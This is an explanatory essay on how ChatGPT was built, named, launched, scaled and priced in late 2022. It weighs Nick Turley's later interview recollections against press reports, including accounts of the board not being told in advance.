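# Nick Turley's accounts of the ChatGPT launch in November 2022

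## What did OpenAI release in November 2022, and where has Turley told the story?

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions and requests in ordinary language. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released it on the web as a free experiment on 30 November 2022. By March 2026 about 900 million people were using it every week, according to *ChatGPT* (2026), an episode of the investors' podcast BG2Pod. Nick Turley, a product manager who joined OpenAI in 2022, ran ChatGPT for most of that time. In interviews since late 2024, he has described the launch as a small, hurried test that its makers expected to switch off. He also draws the lesson that a company finds out what an AI system is good for, and where it goes wrong, by letting the public use it.

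### A free web page and a tweet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT with little more than a blog post and a tweet from its chief executive, Sam Altman. Anyone with an OpenAI account could open a page and start typing. Altman called it an "early demo of what's possible", according to The Decoder's article from the time, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. In the blog post, OpenAI (2022) called it a research preview, meaning an early public release offered to gather feedback, with no promise of reliability.

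ChatGPT ran on a language model from the GPT-3.5 family, which OpenAI had finished training early in 2022. Engineers train such a model on a huge amount of text, adjusting it to better predict what comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it may not answer a question or follow an instruction. If asked to summarise an article, for example, it may write more of the article instead.

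Instruction following deals with this problem by training a language model to do what a request asks instead of merely continuing the text. Turley used summarising as his example when he explained it to the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky in *Nick Turley*. OpenAI already had such a model, InstructGPT, and described ChatGPT as its sibling. The researchers added conversation over several turns, so that a user could follow up or object.

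OpenAI described the training method in its launch post. Human trainers first wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these with the older InstructGPT examples, which it had converted to dialogues, and trained ChatGPT to imitate both.

OpenAI then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. OpenAI picked one of the bot's messages at random from its chats with trainers, generated several alternatives, and had the trainers rank them. It used the rankings to build a separate reward model, which scores an answer higher the more it resembles what trainers preferred. An algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization then shifted the chatbot in small steps towards higher-scoring answers. OpenAI repeated the process several times.

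The post shows the difference this made by comparing two answers to a prompt about Christopher Columbus arriving in the US in 2015. InstructGPT produced a few cheerful sentences about how much he enjoyed the visit. ChatGPT's answer began by noting that Columbus died in 1506, then described an imagined visit.

OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, and gave three reasons this was hard to fix. Nothing in the reinforcement learning stage checked answers against the truth. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. Training it to imitate human answers could also mislead it, because the right answer depends on what information the model has, while trainers wrote from their own knowledge. ChatGPT was also long-winded, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. It guessed what ambiguous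 requests meant instead of asking for clarification, and a small change of wording could turn a refusal into a correct answer. It sometimes complied with harmful requests, and OpenAI expected its content filter to miss some harmful material and flag some that was harmless.

Turley told Rachitsky that GPT-3.5 had been available for at least six months through OpenAI's API, the paid interface developers use to build its models into their own software, and that anyone could have made something similar to ChatGPT. Andrew Mayne, who hosts the company's podcast, went further in its episode about the launch (OpenAI, 2025), saying that, judging by test scores, ChatGPT was the same model with an interface on it.

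That is roughly right about the underlying model, but it leaves out the dialogue training. The models on the API also differed in their training. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* quoted the data company Scale, which explained that the older davinci-002 had learned from human-written demonstrations, whereas the new davinci-003 had gone through RLHF. So for most of 2022 developers had a model closely related to ChatGPT, though Turley concedes that an outsider's version might not have been quite as good.

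### How OpenAI released models before

OpenAI had been more guarded with its earlier systems. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text generator, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive writing. It published a small version first and larger ones over the next nine months. GPT-3, in 2020, stayed on the company's own servers. Developers had to apply for access to the API, and OpenAI could monitor how they used it and cut off their access. DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, opened in the spring of 2022 with a waitlist. ChatGPT had no waitlist, and Rachitsky counts this in *Inside ChatGPT* among the accidental decisions that turned out to matter.

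Iterative deployment is OpenAI's policy of releasing successive AI systems to the public and using what it learns from each to correct the next. With GPT-2, by contrast, the company released larger and larger versions of one model to slow the release. The policy is older than ChatGPT. In the launch post, OpenAI presented the chatbot as the latest step in the policy and credited some of its safeguards to lessons from GPT-3 and from Codex, a model for writing computer code.

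OpenAI also collected feedback to learn from. Users could report bad answers and mistakes by the content filter from within the page, and a feedback contest offered up to $500 in API credits. The company especially wanted reports of harmful answers that turn up in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to trick the model.

VentureBeat quoted the sentence about iterative deployment on launch day, so OpenAI had committed to the policy in print before it knew how the release would go. This makes it less likely that Turley, when he praises early release, is attributing a lucky success to a policy made up afterward.

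Turley's description of the earlier period doesn't quite fit with that. On the OpenAI podcast he compared the old way of shipping models to shipping hardware, because launches were rare and expensive and each one had to be right. He said the work began to look like software around the time of ChatGPT, with frequent updates that could be withdrawn. Both descriptions are probably accurate, since the steps existed in 2022 but were few and large.

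Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer and the other guest on that episode, gave a reason for taking smaller ones. He said there is no level of capability at which everyone agrees that a model has suddenly become useful, so on that view a lab that waits for an obvious moment to release will not find one.

### Turley's route to ChatGPT

Turley had led product work at two consumer software companies, Dropbox and then Instacart. In 2022 he wrote to Joanne Jang, whom he knew from Dropbox and who now worked at OpenAI, hoping to get past the DALL-E 2 waitlist. She told him he would have to interview for a job first. He has told this story at least twice, to Rachitsky and on BG2, and the details match.

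Nobody at OpenAI had a clear role for Turley. As he remembers it, his first task was to fix the blinds, "or something like that", and after that he sent out non-disclosure agreements. He asked what the agreements were for, learned that OpenAI needed them to talk to users, and realised he knew how to do that. He then did product work, at first on the developer side.

Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI's Nick Turley on transforming ChatGPT into an operating system*, writes that Turley joined OpenAI in 2022 "as the head of ChatGPT". That cannot be literally true, because ChatGPT did not exist when he arrived. The acknowledgments in the launch post fit his own account better, since they list "Nicholas Turley" without a title among more than eighty names. He gained influence later, and a profile for The Information by Muppidi, Drew and colleagues described him as a little-known executive who had become one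 of the company's most influential leaders.

In a reorganisation after the BG2 interview, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, moved Turley to lead products for businesses and put Ashley Alexander in charge of consumer products, according to TokenFeed's *OpenAI reorganizes again this time with a single agentic vision*, which summarises a report in The Verge.

### The interviews

Turley's accounts of the launch mostly date from the summer of 2025. Rachitsky introduced his conversation as Turley's first major podcast interview, although OpenAI's own episode with Turley had come out more than five weeks earlier. Rachitsky recorded the conversation the day before OpenAI launched GPT-5, a major new model. Alex Heath interviewed Turley the week after GPT-5 launched, while users were still angry that an older model had disappeared. The interview, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s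 next*, was for The Verge's podcast Decoder.

| Date | Where, and with whom | What it adds about the launch |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | The Verge, feature article | The earliest of the five, two years after the event |
| 1 July 2025 | OpenAI's podcast, with Andrew Mayne as host and Mark Chen as fellow guest | The first four days as Turley saw them; Chen on doubts the night before |
| 9 August 2025 | Lenny's Podcast, with Rachitsky | The hackathon, the ten-day sprint, how OpenAI set the subscription price |
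| August 2025 | Decoder, with Heath | ChatGPT as a throwaway prototype for a broader "super assistant" |
| 15 March 2026 | BG2Pod, with Apoorv Agrawal of the investment firm Altimeter | A plan to close the demo after a month |

All of these accounts are Turley's recollections, given between two and a little over three years after the launch, which made his career. He told Rachitsky that he likes to repeat the story at OpenAI's internal hackathons because he wants staff to feel that they can ship their own ideas.

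Stories told for that purpose tend to get neater, and Turley's shows a small sign of this. In August 2025 he said the plan had been to come back after the holidays, collect the data and wind ChatGPT down. By March 2026 he was saying the plan had been to wind it down after a month. The two versions are compatible, but the later one is more exact, and memories don't usually become more exact with time.

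Turley said on the OpenAI podcast that everyone remembers those weeks slightly differently and that the days before launch were a blur. He also complained to Rachitsky that outsiders see far more intention in the early decisions than there was. Both remarks count in his favour, since an executive polishing his reputation would more likely have claimed some foresight.

The OpenAI podcast needs the most caution. Turley's employer produced it, and the host, Mayne, was a former colleague who calls both guests "fun to work with at OpenAI" in *My interview with the team who made ChatGPT*. Mayne also offers his own memories of the launch, and in that conversation he says "low key research preview", a phrase that is easy to credit to Turley. Chen, not Turley, describes a colleague testing the model with ten hard questions and talks of letting models "have contact with the world". Heath was a tougher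 interviewer, but he pressed Turley on users' emotional attachment to the product, and the launch came up only because a former colleague of Turley's had sent in a question about why ChatGPT still looks like a chatbot.

Anyone quoting these conversations from automatic transcripts should check them against the audio. In one transcript of the OpenAI (2025) episode, Turley describes a "conspiracy" inside the company over whether the model was good enough to launch. A second transcript has "Condor AC" at that point, and the word he used was almost certainly "controversy". The second transcript also has no speaker names. Turley uses the phrase "contact with reality", Mayne asks what it means, and Chen answers. Without the names, a reader would naturally attribute Chen's answer to Turley.

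The other transcripts have similar errors. In the opening of Rachitsky's, Turley's line about setting out to build a super assistant appears under Rachitsky's name. An automatic summary of the BG2 episode lists Brad Gerstner, one of the show's regular hosts, as the interviewer, but BG2Pod's episode notes name Agrawal.

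## How was ChatGPT made and named, and what did its makers expect?

Turley traces ChatGPT to a frustration with OpenAI's API. The company wanted to learn from people using its models, but selling access to developers turned out to be a slow way to do that. He said on Lenny's Podcast that changing a model broke the apps customers had built on it, which limited how much OpenAI could experiment, and that users' feedback reached OpenAI only through developers. Around the time GPT-4, the next and more capable model, finished training, OpenAI decided to make a consumer product itself.

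### From a meeting bot to an open-ended chat

The work started with a hackathon, where volunteers from around OpenAI built quick prototypes of their ideas on GPT-4. As Turley remembers it, everyone's idea was some kind of "super assistant". In August 2025 ChatGPT still ran on SA (super assistant) Server, a code base meant only for the hackathon.

Some of the prototypes were narrower. One was a bot that dialled into meetings and might eventually have helped to run them. Another was a coding tool, which Turley now thinks was probably ahead of its time. Testers wanted to use both for everything else as well, because the underlying model could do so much more.

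After a couple of months, Turley says, the team "ran out of patience" with specialised products and decided to ship something open-ended to see what mix of tasks people would actually use it for. The same volunteers built it. One came from the supercomputing team and had once made an iPhone app, and another was a researcher who had written some server code.

The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) gives a different explanation for ChatGPT's breadth. Its reporter interviewed Turley, the researchers Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, and the engineering lead Sulman Choudhry. In this account, the team noticed the model's obvious limitations and debated whether to confine it to meetings, writing or coding. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, argued for keeping it broad.

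Turley credits the testers with the move to a general tool, while The Verge credits Schulman. Both may be right, since Schulman's argument would have been easier to win once testers had used the narrow prototypes for other purposes. In either case, before releasing anything to the public, OpenAI learned from a small private test that people wanted a general tool.

### Ten days of product work

Turley's best-known claim about the making of ChatGPT is that it took ten days to go from the decision to ship to the release. When Rachitsky asked whether the ten days had run from the hackathon to Altman's tweet, Turley said the hackathon came much earlier. He said the research, which grew out of instruction following, took "way longer". Even so, Rachitsky's notes to the episode describe an "original hackathon team that shipped ChatGPT in just 10 days".

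On OpenAI's podcast, Turley said he thought that weeks before the launch, the team had not yet started on the project. He presumably meant the chat product itself, given the months of prototyping he described to Rachitsky.

The Verge reports a two-week sprint rather than a ten-day one. With two weeks of November left, Schulman made the final decision to launch on the last day of the month, and the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans. Two weeks contain ten working days, so both figures may well refer to the same period.

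The two accounts differ more on how the team spent the time. Turley describes turning research into a product and cutting many features along the way. Kim told The Verge that much of the system already existed by then but nobody had tested it for security vulnerabilities. The team therefore put much of its effort into red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave before release to find its faults.

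The Verge also starts the story earlier, in December 2021, with WebGPT, a tool that could search the internet and write answers from what it found. The team liked its conversational interface and began to put a similar one on GPT-3.5.

This is consistent with the hackathon story. The model could hold a conversation because of two research projects, WebGPT and InstructGPT, the sibling named in the launch post. The hackathon explains who packaged the model and why they decided not to specialise. Turley, a product manager, naturally tells the hackathon part. But OpenAI had been working towards the chat format for most of a year, and had demonstrated a chatbot at Microsoft's developer conference earlier in 2022, to almost no interest. Anyone who heard only Turley's version might think the format came late and almost by chance.

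### What the team left out

The biggest omission was GPT-4. The hackathon had used it, and The Verge reports that OpenAI was already developing it with web browsing and a tool for running code, so there was a good case for waiting. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* quotes a later interview in which Altman said that OpenAI had long since finished training GPT-4 and was still working out how to release it gradually. GPT-3.5 was presumably the easier choice for a quick test because developers had been using it for months.

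ChatGPT also launched without a history of past conversations. Turley said on the OpenAI podcast that the team expected people to want one, and that it was the first thing users asked for. He also said that staff argued a good deal about the interface. He described the team as "very, very principled" about keeping the scope small, because it wanted feedback and data as soon as possible.

Turley said somebody could always ask whether two more weeks of training would improve the model, and he is glad the team did not take the extra time. Kim and Fedus recall colleagues who wanted to wait for something more polished. Those colleagues could point to Galactica, a Meta model that had just gone offline after producing false research.

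The approaching holidays gave the team a deadline, which settled some of these arguments. Mayne, the host, said that anything that missed a certain point in November tended to slip to February. Turley replied that this was more typical of big technology companies and that OpenAI was a bit more flexible, but he agreed that the break was a "natural forcing function".

### A name for a demo

Until about a day before the launch, the product was called "Chat with GPT-3.5". Turley has told this story in at least three interviews with little variation. The renaming was a split-second decision according to The Verge and a late-night one according to the OpenAI podcast. When Mayne asked whether that meant the night before, Turley answered "roughly" and added that it might have been the day before.

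The original name was deliberately unappealing. Turley told Rachitsky that the team was trying to be "as nerdy as we could" because it had made a research demo and not a product. The name included a version number, which suited a test of one particular model but would have gone out of date as soon as OpenAI replaced that model. The shorter name avoided this problem, but Turley says the team changed the name because the long one was hard to say.

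Turley called the replacement name, ChatGPT, "slightly better but still really bad" and told The Verge that plain "Chat" might have been the better choice. OpenAI bought the address chat.com in mid-2023 for more than $10 million in cash and stock. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", which describes how engineers build and train the model. Chen joked that half of OpenAI's own researchers don't know what the letters stand for.

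### Ten questions, fifty testers and a betting pool

Chen says on the OpenAI podcast that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, also asked the model ten hard questions the night before the launch. He recalls that Sutskever got an answer he found acceptable "maybe only on five of them", and that there was then a real decision about whether to launch at all.

This doesn't quite fit with Schulman making the final decision two weeks earlier. Perhaps he set the date and Sutskever's test reopened the question. Chen says the doubts arose because people who build models get used to them very quickly and forget how they would seem to a newcomer.

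Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, remembered a similar mood in February 2023, only a few months after the launch. "None of us were that enamored by it," he told Forbes, in an interview that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on ChatGPT's third anniversary. Brockman's remark is better evidence than most of the later ones because he made it so soon. Fedus was just as modest in another early interview, telling Heaven in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, for MIT Technology Review, that the team "didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance".

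Some signs were better. The team gave the prototype to about 50 friends and family members, and Turley emailed each of them daily to ask how it was going. Fedus told The Verge he could not recall exact figures but thought about 10 percent of the group (around five people) used it daily. Kim remembers two of the testers, both company founders, talking to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

The Verge says the team only later came to see this as evidence of staying power. In November 2022 it would have been reasonable to read it as a warning, because 90 percent of a friendly test group did not make a daily habit of ChatGPT, even with a product manager writing to them every day. Two founders' extreme enthusiasm was a clue to how much some people would come to rely on it, but nobody could have estimated demand from two people.

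The Verge describes a Slack poll in which most OpenAI employees predicted between 10,000 and 50,000 users. When someone suggested a million, others called that wildly optimistic. The Atlantic, citing one employee, reported in November 2023 that staff ran a betting pool on the number of users in the first week and that the highest guess was 100,000 (quoted in Willison 2023).

If the poll and the pool were the same event, one of these reports has the top guess wrong. They could equally have been separate events, or someone may have mentioned a million without betting on it. The typical forecast was low in both reports, but ChatGPT passed a million users within five days.

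Kim added that the team thought the public would respond with either total indifference or active contempt. Altman's announcement was a little more hopeful. He called ChatGPT "very much a research release", but in the same thread he predicted that language interfaces would be "a big deal". He could have believed that about language interfaces in general and still expected little from this version.

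### The plan to switch it off

Turley goes further than his colleagues in saying that the team meant to wind ChatGPT down after the holidays or, in a later account, after a month. His earliest account is milder. He told The Verge in December 2024 that he remembered thinking the team would release ChatGPT and return after the holiday "to look at the learnings". He added that he would never have launched right before a holiday week if he had expected a hit. Fedus and Kim describe low hopes in the same article, but it mentions no plan to close the demo.

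The evidence that several people expected little from ChatGPT is about as strong as any in this story. The evidence for a planned wind-down is much weaker and comes mainly from what Turley began to say in 2025. Such a plan is still plausible, because OpenAI had promised nobody a permanent service, and a demo that attracted 20,000 people would have been easy to close and hard to justify keeping.

### Who decided, and why the hurry?

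Fedus and Kim told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote and that he and Altman pushed for an early release. Turley's account to Rachitsky, heard alone, could suggest that the decision was Turley's. He said that after so much prototyping he simply declared that the team would ship within ten days, and it did.

Their account of who had the authority to decide is more likely. The company was split over the release, and a co-founder and the chief executive were in a better position to settle that than a product manager who had joined that year with no clear role. Turley was talking about pace when he made his remark, and it makes good sense as a description of how he set the pace once others had agreed to go ahead.

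The disagreement over why OpenAI released ChatGPT is harder to resolve. Turley always says the reason was to learn. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven much the same within months of the launch, describing the preview partly as an attempt to fix flaws by collecting public feedback.

Reporters found a second motive, which was to beat competitors. According to Willison's summary, The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies. The Verge, citing the same newspaper, reports that some team members worried competitors would reach the market first. According to The Atlantic's third-anniversary article, excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, Altman hoped both to beat a competitor and to see how ordinary people would use the product. He went ahead even though some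 employees feared that OpenAI was rushing it out unfinished.

The worry was reasonable. Thibault Sottiaux, who runs OpenAI's coding tool Codex, worked at Google until 2024 and says his team there built something very similar to ChatGPT a year earlier, called LMChat. He said Google was too nervous to release it, and its laboratory DeepMind was not allowed to launch products that might hurt Google's business, as reported by Jay (2026) in *赛博义父Tibo爆料：谷歌早一年就做出了ChatGPT，硬是没敢发！*. His account supports Turley's remark to Rachitsky that many other companies had the technology and never shipped it, though it does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew about LMChat in 2022.

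The desire to learn explains why the team released a demo better than it explains why they did so in ten days. Turley says the team planned to look at the results after the holidays, so with a short delay they would have lost a few weeks of data at most. Fear of a rival explains the rush better. The holiday deadline also explains some of it, if Mayne is right that the alternative was February. The Atlantic's version, which includes both motives, fits the facts best, and Turley's is more incomplete than wrong. He was explaining his company's philosophy on a podcast and had little reason to bring up the competition.

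### Who knew about the launch?

According to The Atlantic's 2023 report, the launch of ChatGPT was so low-key that many employees who weren't directly involved, "including those in safety functions", didn't realise it had happened. This is compatible with the red teaming that Kim describes, since the launch team could have tested the system without telling everyone who worked on safety. But it means that some of the people best placed to object, or to watch for trouble in the first days, had no chance to do so.

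Some board members did not know either. Helen Toner, who was a director of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, said on The TED AI Show in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." Fortune (2024) reported this as part of a larger accusation that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and in some cases lied to it.

OpenAI did not deny it. A spokesperson referred Engadget (*OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*) to a statement by Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, saying that the company was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". Altman replied in more detail, saying that ChatGPT was a low-key preview of a model that had been available for about eight months, that nobody expected what followed, and that he had "talked a lot with our board about a release plan". He did not claim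 to have given the board notice of this particular launch, only to have discussed a general plan.

The matter came up again in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Jurors watched a recorded deposition in which Toner repeated that she had learned of the launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in The Verge's live coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, add that she saw screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. But according to Business Insider's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, Toner first heard of the release when an employee asked another director whether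 the board knew about it.

Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about such a big release without any communication. She said it was the first concern about Altman that she raised internally. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* describes this as turmoil during preparations for the release, but the directors could hardly have complained beforehand if nobody had told them about it. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims were about OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict is little evidence of who knew about the launch.

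The board members who didn't know about the launch in advance were the outside directors, whose job was to supervise Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Those three were also directors in November 2022, and if Chen's story is right, Sutskever was testing ChatGPT the night before its release.

Altman's defence depends on the launch having looked too small to report, and the staff forecasts support him on that. But OpenAI's leaders disagreed enough to need a deciding vote and, by Chen's account, were still unsure on the last night before the launch. That counts against him, since one email would have been enough to tell the other directors.

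## What happened when the users arrived?

On OpenAI's podcast, Turley described his reaction day by day. On day one he wondered whether the dashboard was broken and showing the wrong numbers. On day two he saw that Japanese Reddit users had found ChatGPT, and thought it might be a local craze. On day three he could tell it was going viral but was sure it would "die off". By day four he believed it would change the world.

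Turley's colleagues also remember the surge in traffic from Japan. The Verge reports that users there crashed the site within hours of the launch, while the researchers slept. According to The Stack, Evan Morikawa, who managed the engineers, said in a 2023 talk that traffic rose so fast that the team first mistook it for an attack. A blogger who took notes on the talk, nrasadi (2023), explains that the surge came from the time difference. Midnight in San Francisco is five in the afternoon in Japan, so the apparent local craze Turley noticed was at least partly due to the time of day.

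Turley's account of day four is harder to believe. When he told Rachitsky the story the following month, he didn't divide it into days. He said he first suspected the dashboard was wrong, then expected the excitement to fade, then saw that people kept coming back, though he didn't understand why. Four days is also too short to tell whether people will still be using a product in three months, a question he called "the elephant in the room early on".

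Mayne remembers Altman telling the company's Christmas party, several weeks after the launch, that it had been exciting to watch but that, "the Internet being the Internet", it would die down. Mayne thinks everyone felt that way. He says he knew what was going to happen only when the cartoon South Park made fun of ChatGPT. If Altman still believed in December that the excitement would fade, either Turley realized unusually early that it would last, or he has compressed several weeks into one line.

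### A million, 30 million or 100 million

ChatGPT gained a million users in its first five days, 20 to 100 times as many as most of the staff had guessed. The figure of one million came from Altman, and Willison describes it as a count of sign-ups, so it includes people who tried the chatbot once and never returned.

Figures for ChatGPT's users two months after launch differ widely. The Verge reported more than 30 million users, while Chow (2023), writing in TIME, reported 100 million monthly active users for January. Analysts at the bank UBS also estimated 100 million, the figure most people quote. They called ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer app in history, since TikTok had taken nine months to reach that number and Instagram about two and a half years.

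The 30 million figure has a better source than the 100 million. The New York Times got it from two people who knew the figures, and who also reported roughly five million visits a day. The 100 million came from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic, partly from browser extensions. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, trusts the 30 million much more, and he is probably right.

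Different definitions can't explain the gap. A monthly active user is someone who used the product at least once that month, so the number of people who have ever used it must be at least as large. Five million visits a day make about 150 million a month. That is five visits each for 30 million people, which is believable for a product people were finding uses for. If there were 100 million users, at least half would have visited only once. An outside estimate of traffic may also include people who saw an error page and left.

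Altman did eventually announce 100 million users, and weekly ones, but not until November 2023, as the newsletter writer Gergely notes in *Scaling ChatGPT*.

### Why the site kept going down

Turley says ChatGPT was "down all the time in the beginning". OpenAI ran out of GPUs, the chips that run the model, and database connections, the limited channels its servers use to read and save data. Some of its suppliers also capped how many requests it could send them. The database and supplier problems are common when a website grows quickly, and a company that expected heavy traffic could have prepared for them. The GPU shortage was much harder to fix.

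Morikawa explained why in an account for Gergely. The software splits a user's message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. It multiplies these by the model's weights, which are hundreds of billions of numbers adjusted in training, to get a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so a reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 rounds.

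In each round the model also has to relate the tokens to one another, so the work grows with the square of the length. By Morikawa's rough count, the 100th token takes about 10,000 operations and the 1,000th takes about a million. Engineers avoid most of this work by saving the intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache, so each round needs new calculations only for the latest token.

The cache has to be in the GPU's own memory, because moving data in from elsewhere in the machine is about 100 times slower. That memory is expensive and limited. The model's weights take up most of it, and all the users' conversations share the rest. When someone left a conversation idle for too long, the system deleted its cache to make room for others. If the person came back, the GPUs had to process the whole conversation again. More users could therefore lead to more deletions and more repeated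 work, so the GPUs' workload could grow faster than the number of users. Morikawa says memory ran out more often than computing power did.

The team also had trouble telling how full its machines were. The usual measure of GPU load showed only whether a GPU was doing any arithmetic at all, so the engineers eventually watched how much of the cache was in use and how many requests each GPU was handling together. Handling requests together saves time because the GPU can read the model's weights once for the whole batch.

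When traffic jumped, OpenAI could not rent more servers the way most web companies do, because there were no more GPUs to buy or rent. It used whatever chips it could find in Microsoft's data centres around the world. Some were far from the users, but OpenAI accepted this because generating an answer took much longer than sending it. Morikawa says the message that ChatGPT was "at capacity" was true.

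During outages, visitors saw a polite notice that ChatGPT was down and a short poem about it, which Turley thinks GPT-3 wrote. The team called this page the "fail whale", after the picture Twitter once showed when its site was overloaded. They got by with it through the winter break, but Turley says that when they came back, they agreed this was "clearly not viable".

### Free, and open to everyone at once

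The team had expected some of this. Turley told Rachitsky that they debated a waitlist because they "really knew" that the systems could not scale. Morikawa recalls worrying that the GPUs would run out, and some "internal buzz" about ChatGPT going viral. This seems at odds with the low forecasts. Perhaps the engineers, who would have to deal with a rush, took the possibility more seriously than the colleagues who were guessing in a poll.

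OpenAI launched ChatGPT without a waitlist, and Turley thinks this mattered because everyone could try it at the same time and watch what others did with it. Newcomers to a tool that can do almost anything usually don't know what to use it for, which he calls an "empty box problem". Airtable, which makes software for building databases, had to supply templates. ChatGPT's users gave one another ideas, much as owners of the Instant Pot, an electric cooker, share recipes online.

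Turley also learned from the users. He read viral TikTok posts that, he says, had 2,000 use cases in the comments, many of them new to him. Rachitsky's episode notes call these comments "a primary user research channel", which is probably too strong. In the weeks after the launch, Turley also filled his calendar with 15-minute interviews. He normally stops interviewing when he can predict what the next person will say, but with ChatGPT he kept hearing new things. He hired data scientists before he built a product team.

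Turley's argument for open access is plausible, though the effect of having no waitlist is hard to separate from that of charging nothing. People would have posted screenshots even with a waitlist, but someone who saw one could not have tried the same thing a minute later. He also thinks OpenAI underrated how much it mattered that ChatGPT was free, since the underlying model was not new.

ChatGPT was still less open than it could have been, because users had to log in. Altman had opposed the login from about "day one", Turley said on BG2Pod. OpenAI kept it for a long time, partly because the company lacked the GPUs to serve everyone who would use ChatGPT without one. Dropping the login later gave ChatGPT one of its biggest boosts.

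Soon after the launch, an engineer noticed traffic that didn't look like it came from the normal web page, and the team worked out that a group had reverse-engineered ChatGPT's internal connection. Instead of blocking them, OpenAI told the model to answer all the group's requests as a cat. Staff then joined the group's chat server to watch its members find out, The Stack reports.

### Twenty dollars a month

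Turley says that OpenAI introduced a subscription to turn people away at busy times. Anyone who really needed ChatGPT could pay for guaranteed access, and the others would have to wait. He told BG2Pod that this seemed the fairest way to do it.

Turley had to set the price in a hurry and remembers having a "kind of panic attack". He called someone very good at pricing but didn't have time to use most of the advice, and he posted a Google Form on OpenAI's Discord chat server. Its four questions came from the top result of a Google search. Rachitsky recognised them as the Van Westendorp survey, which the Dutch economist Peter van Westendorp introduced in 1976.

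The form, OpenAI's *Waitlist for professional ChatGPT access*, confirms this part of the story. It describes an experimental paid version with no blackouts, fast responses and at least twice the normal daily limit on messages. Having launched without a waitlist, OpenAI now had one for people who wanted to pay. It asked them to name four monthly prices:

| The price at which ChatGPT would be... | As the price rises, the share of people who agree... |
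|---|---|
| so cheap that they would doubt its quality | falls |
| a bargain | falls |
| starting to get expensive, but still worth some thought | rises |
| too expensive to consider | rises |

An analyst uses the answers to work out how many people would agree with each description at each possible price. At $15, for example, everyone who named $15 or more as suspiciously cheap would find the product too cheap, and everyone who named $15 or less as starting to get expensive would find it expensive. On a graph of the results, two lines fall as the price increases, and they cross the two lines that rise.

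The acceptable range starts where "too cheap" crosses "starting to get expensive". Below that price, more people doubt the quality than mind the cost. The range ends where "a bargain" crosses "too expensive", because above that price more people would refuse to buy than would see a good deal. Between these points is a price that as many people find too low as too high, which users of the method often call the optimal price.

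Turley did not tell Rachitsky what the answers were, only that this was "kind of how we got to $20". The survey was also an odd choice, because it measures which prices people consider reasonable but doesn't estimate how many would pay, which OpenAI needed to know to set a price that would reduce demand. People who follow a company's Discord server are also likely to be keener than the average user.

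Fortune (2023) reported in January that the subscription would cost $42 a month. OpenAI settled on $20 in February. Turley recalls that the team was debating something "slightly higher", which understates the difference if $42 was a serious proposal. He also jokes that an article the next morning marvelled at the "four genius questions". Gizmodo wrote about the form at the time, but called the questions "probing".

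Turley's account leaves out that OpenAI was thinking about revenue as well as rationing from the start. In a Discord message about the paid version, quoted on the site techyes, OpenAI said it was starting to think about how to "monetize" ChatGPT and called this one way to "ensure its long-term viability". Altman had already warned that he would have to charge at some point. The benefits listed on the form still fit Turley's explanation well, since they were mostly ways around the overcrowding.

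Once the site was stable, the team considered going back to a free product. They kept the subscription to limit access to GPT-4, which they could not run for everyone. Eventually so many people were paying $20 that the plan no longer limited access, and Turley says this was the main reason OpenAI added a $200 plan.

OpenAI said in December 2026 that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, including business customers, or roughly one subscriber for every twelve users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The company had announced a billion active users in July, later than it had hoped, according to CTV News, and was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users by late September (ПРАЙМ, 2026, *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек*). These are OpenAI's own figures,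 but they count weekly use, a stricter measure than the monthly estimate that made ChatGPT famous in early 2023.

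## Does the launch show that public release teaches safety as well as product lessons?

Turley told Rachitsky that he had never worked on a product so "empirical in its nature". Most software companies know what a product can do before they release it and only have to find out whether people like it. With AI, he said, much of what a model can do becomes clear only in use, so a company that doesn't stop and watch will miss a lot about the uses and risks.

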